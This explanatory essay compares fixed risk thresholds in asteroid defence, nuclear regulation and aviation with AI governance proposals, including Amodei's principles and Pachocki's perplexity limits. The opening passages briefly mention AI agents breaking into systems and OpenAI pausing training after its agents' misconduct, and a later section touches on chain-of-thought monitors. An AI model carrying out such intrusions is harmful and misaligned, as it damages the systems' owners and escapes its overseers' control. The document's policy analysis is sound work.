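Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2026 without the Hugging Face intrusion, and the possible causes of what followed overlapped. Models were becoming more capable, which made incidents more likely, and the incidents probably encouraged insiders to speak and gave journalists a reason to listen. An analyst who attributes everything that followed to the intrusion may be including the effects of faster progress. The actors' own explanations help only a little, because a company has reasons to call a decision proactive and a president has reasons not to admit yielding to pressure.

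Estimates of around 10% were public for three years before these pauses, which suggests that an estimate alone was not enough to make companies stop training. It doesn't prove this, because a 10% risk that is years away calls for less action than one that may be close. California passed SB 53 in 2025, before any of these intrusions, so governments don't always need an incident to pass a law. OpenAI's two training pauses followed its own agents' misconduct so closely that another main cause is unlikely. Congressional activity jumped after 8 September, which suggests that testimony was the main cause. In both cases, probability estimates seem to have mattered less than a concrete failure or a credible witness.

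If incidents drive action, the response will depend on which accidents come first. A world with a 10% risk and several harmless break-ins may prepare better than one with a 20% risk and no warnings. KTVU's list of intrusions had six entries by the end of September, and there is also the danger Dillon and Tinsley describe, that each intrusion without serious damage gives people another reason to feel that the next one will be harmless too.

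The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, may provide a better test of what prompts action. Democrats did well in the November elections, and Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift. On 2 December Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech and said he would reintroduce his bill to ban superintelligence. He acknowledged that his critics might be right about the risk, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry", which is an argument for acting at almost any probability. Trump will still be president, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If Congress passes a costly law during an uneventful spring, neither a new incident nor an election will explain it. If it does nothing until another company's AI agents break into something important, the case that focusing events drive action will be much stronger.

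## Thresholds fixed in advance, in other fields and in AI

In 2017 a group of space agencies agreed on what to do if an asteroid had more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth, and in 2025 an asteroid passed that threshold and they had to carry out the plan. AI developers have also fixed thresholds in advance, but most of these describe what a model can do and don't include a probability of harm.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

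The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) coordinates the observatories and orbit centres that track asteroids. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), made up of space agencies, would advise on any attempt to deflect one. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* sets three thresholds.

| Chance of impact | Size of object | Time to impact | What follows |
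|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | Over 10 metres | Any | IAWN issues a warning |
| Above 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years | Emergency planning on the ground |
| Above 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years | SMPAG starts planning possible space missions |

SMPAG explains the 1% threshold for warnings as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late, and as a figure that governments and individuals can understand. It did not derive the threshold from costs and losses. The cost-loss rule would probably justify warnings at far lower probabilities, because sending one costs so little.

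A telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. A month later, its estimated chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1%. Three orbit centres, including NASA's and the European Space Agency's (ESA), calculated the probability separately and compared results. On 29 January IAWN notified SMPAG and the UN's space office, which informed national delegations. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave a probability of 1.3% and a size of 40 to 90 metres, and warned of blast damage up to 50 km from the impact. According to the minutes of a meeting the following week, IAWN had never before sent a formal notification, and an asteroid of this size reaches a 1% probability only about once in 50 years (IAWN, 2025).

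At that meeting, on 4 February, IAWN's steering committee also decided to notify governments again if the probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid became too faint to see around April. SMPAG did not know whether the asteroid was over 50 metres across when it had to decide whether to start planning a mission. The *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records that members thought it too early for immediate action and agreed to keep watching. Astronomers meanwhile applied for time on the James Webb Space Telescope to measure the asteroid.

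The probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, then fell below 1% by 21 February and to 0.004% two days later, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025). ESA's figure peaked at 2.8%, and its *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes the rise and fall as expected. New observations narrow the region through which an asteroid might pass. If that region is 100 times as wide as Earth and Earth is inside it, the chance of a hit is roughly 1%. If observations narrow it to 33 Earth widths and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%. Once Earth is outside the region, the chance falls to almost nothing.

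The Webb telescope later put the asteroid's diameter at about 61 metres (Farnocchia, 2026, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*). At that size, it had met both conditions for mission planning for more than three weeks, but nobody could have known this at the time. A 4.3% chance that it would hit the Moon remained until NASA ruled this out with further Webb observations (NASA, 2026).

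### Core damage in nuclear reactors

For four decades, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used probabilities to manage the rare danger of reactor accidents. In 1986 it adopted the goal that these accidents should raise nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident by no more than a thousandth, and it set a similar goal for cancer. Such small increases are hard to measure, so NRC staff also use the goal that each reactor should have less than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of core damage, in which its fuel overheats.

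Engineers calculate the chance of core damage from the failure rates of a plant's parts. In a simplified example, a plant loses outside power once in 20 years. All its backup generators fail in one of every 500 such outages, and in one of every ten of those cases operators don't restore power in time. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage per year. A full assessment adds up the chances of a very large number of such sequences.

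The goal isn't a legal limit on a plant, but the NRC uses the same calculations to make decisions about individual plants. It will not normally consider a licence change that would raise the yearly chance of core damage by more than 1 in 100,000. Under an oversight system introduced in 2000, it also grades many of the faults that inspectors find by how much they raised that chance.

| Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | Grade | Usual response |
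|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Green | Normal inspections |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | White | An extra inspection |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Yellow | A broader extra inspection |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Red | The most intensive inspection |

In 2011, after a cooling-system valve failed at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a red finding and sent in extra inspectors. It can also order a plant to shut down if the owner's performance becomes unacceptable.

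Operators can roughly compare these calculations with experience. The world's power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 reactor-years, with five well-known cases of severe core damage, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one in 4,000 reactor-years, more than twice the rate the NRC's goal allows. The comparison covers many designs and countries, but it is a reason not to take a calculated 1 in 100,000 too literally.

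### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software had reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Within weeks, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analysis projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The aircraft kept flying, and on 10 March 2019 the same software brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and many other authorities had done so. The public learned of the analysis only in December 2019, when a congressional committee released it.

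The FAA had ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the fault recurred, and it expected Boeing to change the software within months. The 15 crashes were projected to happen if Boeing never fixed the software, but officials had to judge the risk during the months before the fix.

A rough calculation shows why that risk could have looked acceptable. If 5,000 aircraft each fly for 30 years, the 15 crashes amount to one per 10,000 aircraft-years. At that rate, about 350 aircraft flying for another six months would have less than a 2% chance of a crash. If a crash kills 170 people and each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is about $30 million. Grounding the fleet for six months would cost airlines and Boeing far more, so on these figures the cost-loss rule would have favoured letting the aircraft fly.

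The estimate was probably far too low. The fleet had flown roughly 150 aircraft-years before the Lion Air crash. At one crash per 10,000 aircraft-years, the chance of a crash that early would have been about 1.5%, which was a reason to suspect a much higher rate. The FAA was also counting on pilots to recognise the fault and respond correctly once it had warned them. The Ethiopian crew took off four months after that warning and still lost control.

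### Why the asteroid threshold was easier to follow

The asteroid threshold was easy to follow partly because crossing it only required IAWN to send a notice and astronomers to keep observing. If the probability had passed 10%, governments would have had to plan for an impact somewhere between the eastern Pacific and South Asia. Nobody knows how well they would have planned, or whether they would have paid for a mission to deflect the asteroid.

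After warning pilots, the FAA's next step was to ground the fleet, which was much more expensive. Its guidelines helped officials judge how urgently a fault needed fixing, but left that decision to them. By contrast, when an NRC inspector finds a fault, the agency has several options between doing nothing and closing the plant.

IAWN had a clear duty to act at a probability that everyone had accepted years earlier, before anyone knew which countries would be in danger. The FAA had to decide when Boeing and its airline customers already had hundreds of aircraft in service. Legal authority alone doesn't explain their different responses, since the FAA could ground aircraft and IAWN could only issue warnings.

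The astronomers' method also had a track record. SMPAG lists three earlier asteroids, including Apophis, whose possible impacts astronomers had ruled out after further observation. The FAA's estimate depended on how pilots would behave in an emergency, which is harder to calculate than an orbit. Estimates of AI catastrophe also depend on human behaviour, and they have no comparable track record. Until they have one, a threshold based on them is easier to defend if crossing it triggers a modest step, such as outside testing or a formal notice to governments.

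### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold for AI limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a regulator might allow no more than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year that a model contributes to an attack killing 1,000 people. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must have stated safeguards in place. One example is the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen.

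Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds because they deal directly with the harm to be avoided. But they don't think anyone can yet estimate the risk reliably enough to base decisions mainly on risk thresholds. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mostly on the capability thresholds.

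Developers have good practical reasons for preferring capability thresholds. They can test in a few weeks whether a model helps novices with laboratory work. To estimate the chance of an attack, they would also need to know how many people want to make a weapon, how many would fail anyway and how many the police would stop. A company that uses a capability threshold also doesn't have to publish the number of deaths it is willing to risk.

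Setting a threshold still requires a judgement about acceptable risk. A company that requires strong safeguards once a model can help novices carry out a biological attack, but not when it can help only trained biologists, has accepted the risk of helping trained biologists. Outsiders could more easily challenge this decision if the company said how many trained biologists it thought might attempt an attack.

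### What the policies and the EU Code contain

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its thresholds, "High" and "Critical", describe abilities that could lead to such harm. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat. The framework sets no maximum probability of severe harm.

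The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes some of its "Critical Capability Levels" in terms of additional expected harm at a severe scale. This comes close to a risk threshold, but the framework gives neither a probability nor an amount of harm. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also had thresholds for abilities such as helping people with basic technical training make weapons and automating Anthropic's own research. The 2026 rewrite dropped the promise to pause and relies more on published risk reports.

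The companies set these thresholds themselves and can revise them. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI can relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which makes the policy least reliable when companies are competing closely. OpenAI must announce any such change and judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk.

Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from the most serious risks, including loss of control and help with weapons. But the estimates can be in words instead of numbers, and the code sets no common maximum level of risk. Each developer defines its own "risk tiers", mainly by capabilities, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The European Commission can challenge those decisions and fine developers,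 though it could more easily show that a developer had skipped an assessment than that it had accepted too much risk.

### From a capability to a probability

Researchers have begun to connect capability thresholds with probabilities of harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, breaks cyber attacks into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they do. In a simpler example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts about human-caused epidemics, deliberate or accidental, that kill more than 100,000 people (*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 2025).

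| Situation | Median estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Without the new AI ability | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| The same ability, with safeguards on models and on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

According to these estimates, the AI ability adds 1.2 percentage points of risk a year. If the event would kill at least 100,000 people, that is an expected loss of at least 1,200 lives a year. Suppose a regulator allowed AI to add no more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An AI model with this ability would add 12 times the limit without safeguards and would just meet it with them. The regulator could then make performance on the virology test a capability threshold and require the safeguards from any developer whose model reached it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend roughly this procedure.

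The least certain part of the estimate is the increase from 0.3% to 1.5%, which rests on expert judgement that can't be safely tested. Most of the experts also expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but when researchers tested this forecast, they found that a model released in 2025 had already done so. This shows that a regulator needs to test models regularly and can't rely on forecasts of when models will reach a threshold, though it doesn't show that the experts were wrong about epidemics.

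### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a system modelled on the FAA, with compulsory outside tests and government power to block the release of dangerous models. In his November 2026 essay, he proposed extending this power to training and to a company's internal use of its models, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The table lists his five principles and the most obvious ways to evade them.

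| Principle | Who decides | Measure | How a company could evade it, or an agency relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before training or internal use | The company, subject to an independent audit | The company's account of its alignment, monitoring and security | Write a report that satisfies the law and reveals little |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed testers | Tests on biology, cyber security, loss of control and national security | Interpret "unacceptable risk" loosely |
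| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators inside the company | What they learn with access like an employee's | Withhold access to protect trade secrets |
| Waiting period before a new model helps build its successors | The law, with an agency able to extend the wait | Whether the model is much more capable | Advance in small steps, or call the work safety research |
| Pacing the frontier | An agency | Capability thresholds, compared with progress on safety | Set the thresholds too high |

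Mowshowitz supports the call for audited risk assessments, but in thezvi he asks who would audit them and decide whether they were good enough. He says Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and uses a separate policy in practice. He also says embedded evaluators haven't received all the access developers promised them, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. An evaluator who can't see a training method may be unable to tell whether a model is much more capable than its predecessor.

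The waiting period of 60 to 90 days would not apply to safety work. It would delay the next model most when AI greatly speeds up research. Suppose the next model would take 12 months to build without help from the newest one, and the newest one multiplies the speed of research by s. A wait of w months then delays the next model by w × (1 – 1/s) months, if the wait is shorter than 12 months. The AI Futures Project has suggested a longer wait, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The table compares the two waiting periods.

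| How much the newest model speeds up research | No wait | Three-month wait | Nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 8 months | 9 months | 11 months |
| 10 times | 1.2 months | 3.9 months | 9.3 months |

A three-month wait delays a developer by one month if AI helps only modestly with research, but it more than triples the time between models if AI makes research ten times faster. Amodei's rule therefore causes little delay if fears of runaway progress are exaggerated, which should make it easier for sceptics to accept.

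The nine-month proposal uses a simpler measure, the date a model finished training. Amodei's version depends on someone deciding that a model is "much more capable", so a company could release five models, each slightly better than the last, and argue that none qualified. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

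Amodei suggests no actual thresholds for the fifth principle. An agency could set strict thresholds and then loosen them under a president who cares more about beating China. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, so California could keep a stricter rule. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the law.

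Others think no rule about the pace of AI development would be enough. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar argues for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and some safety experts say Amodei's proposed slowdown wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. A ban would still need a capability threshold, because someone would have to decide which systems humans can't control, ideally before they are built.

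### Pachocki's shared limits

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits they won't cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i, its average error over N tokens is

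L = –(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ.

This is the log-perplexity, and perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>. Lower values mean better predictions. At a log-perplexity of 0.99, a model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and at 0.7, as if it were choosing between about two.

OpenAI published its scores on its main test dataset. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports which abilities the company associates with those scores.

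| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Major new abilities in cyber security and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | More new abilities expected, but nobody knows which |

Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score. This is an argument for setting limits on a general measure as well as on particular abilities, because developers may not be testing for the next dangerous ability. He thinks AI could bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining (the long first stage of training) as soon as 2027, and he doubts that safety research will keep up.

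Under the proposal, developers would choose the limits together. But Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a starting date (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). He said developers might, for example, have to create a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning, before crossing a limit. The proposal doesn't specify how to measure such an achievement or who would verify it (International Business Times, 2026, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*). Companies that wanted to continue could therefore agree that a modest improvement in monitoring was enough.

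They could also get around the measure, because perplexity covers only pretraining. In the list of weaknesses quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without improving their scores. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly all the progress between those two models.

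Scores also depend on how a developer divides text into tokens, because they measure the average error per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 200. A model that splits the passage into 250 tokens scores 0.8, while one that splits it into 200 longer tokens scores 1.0 and appears much less capable. Developers could fix this by measuring error per character, but to compare scores they would also need to use the same test data and keep it out of training. Microsoft's AI chief has objected that different laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

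Even without manipulation, scores will get harder to interpret. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach a score of zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects that as models approach this minimum, smaller improvements in score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. If he is right, limits set at equal score intervals would allow a larger gain in ability at each step.

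### Whether a precise limit could make danger acceptable

A numerical limit can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a regulator allows a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, and a developer calculates a chance of 1 in 20,000 for its new model. The developer can release the model with official approval, even though the calculation might be wrong by a factor of 100. The developer also has a motive to choose favourable assumptions. If the calculation multiplies six guesses, lowering each by a fifth reduces the result by 74%.

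One reply is that the regulator should make the developer include the chance that its analysis is wrong, as Bostrom recommends. If the analysis has a 5% chance of being seriously wrong, and the yearly chance of catastrophe would then be 1 in 100, the possibility of error alone contributes a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. The developer would have to improve its evidence before releasing the model. The 5% is a judgement too, and the regulator shouldn't leave it to the developer. But without a number, a company can accept the same risk by calling its safeguards "sufficient", and outsiders have no calculation to check.

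The NRC uses calculations of core damage to supplement its engineering rules, and a low result doesn't excuse a plant from having emergency cooling. An AI regulator could likewise add to a developer's duties when a risk estimate is high, but require basic precautions, such as outside testing and protecting models from theft, however low the estimate is. Some developers would then pay for precautions that their models didn't need, which is tolerable for testing but much harder to justify for a long halt.
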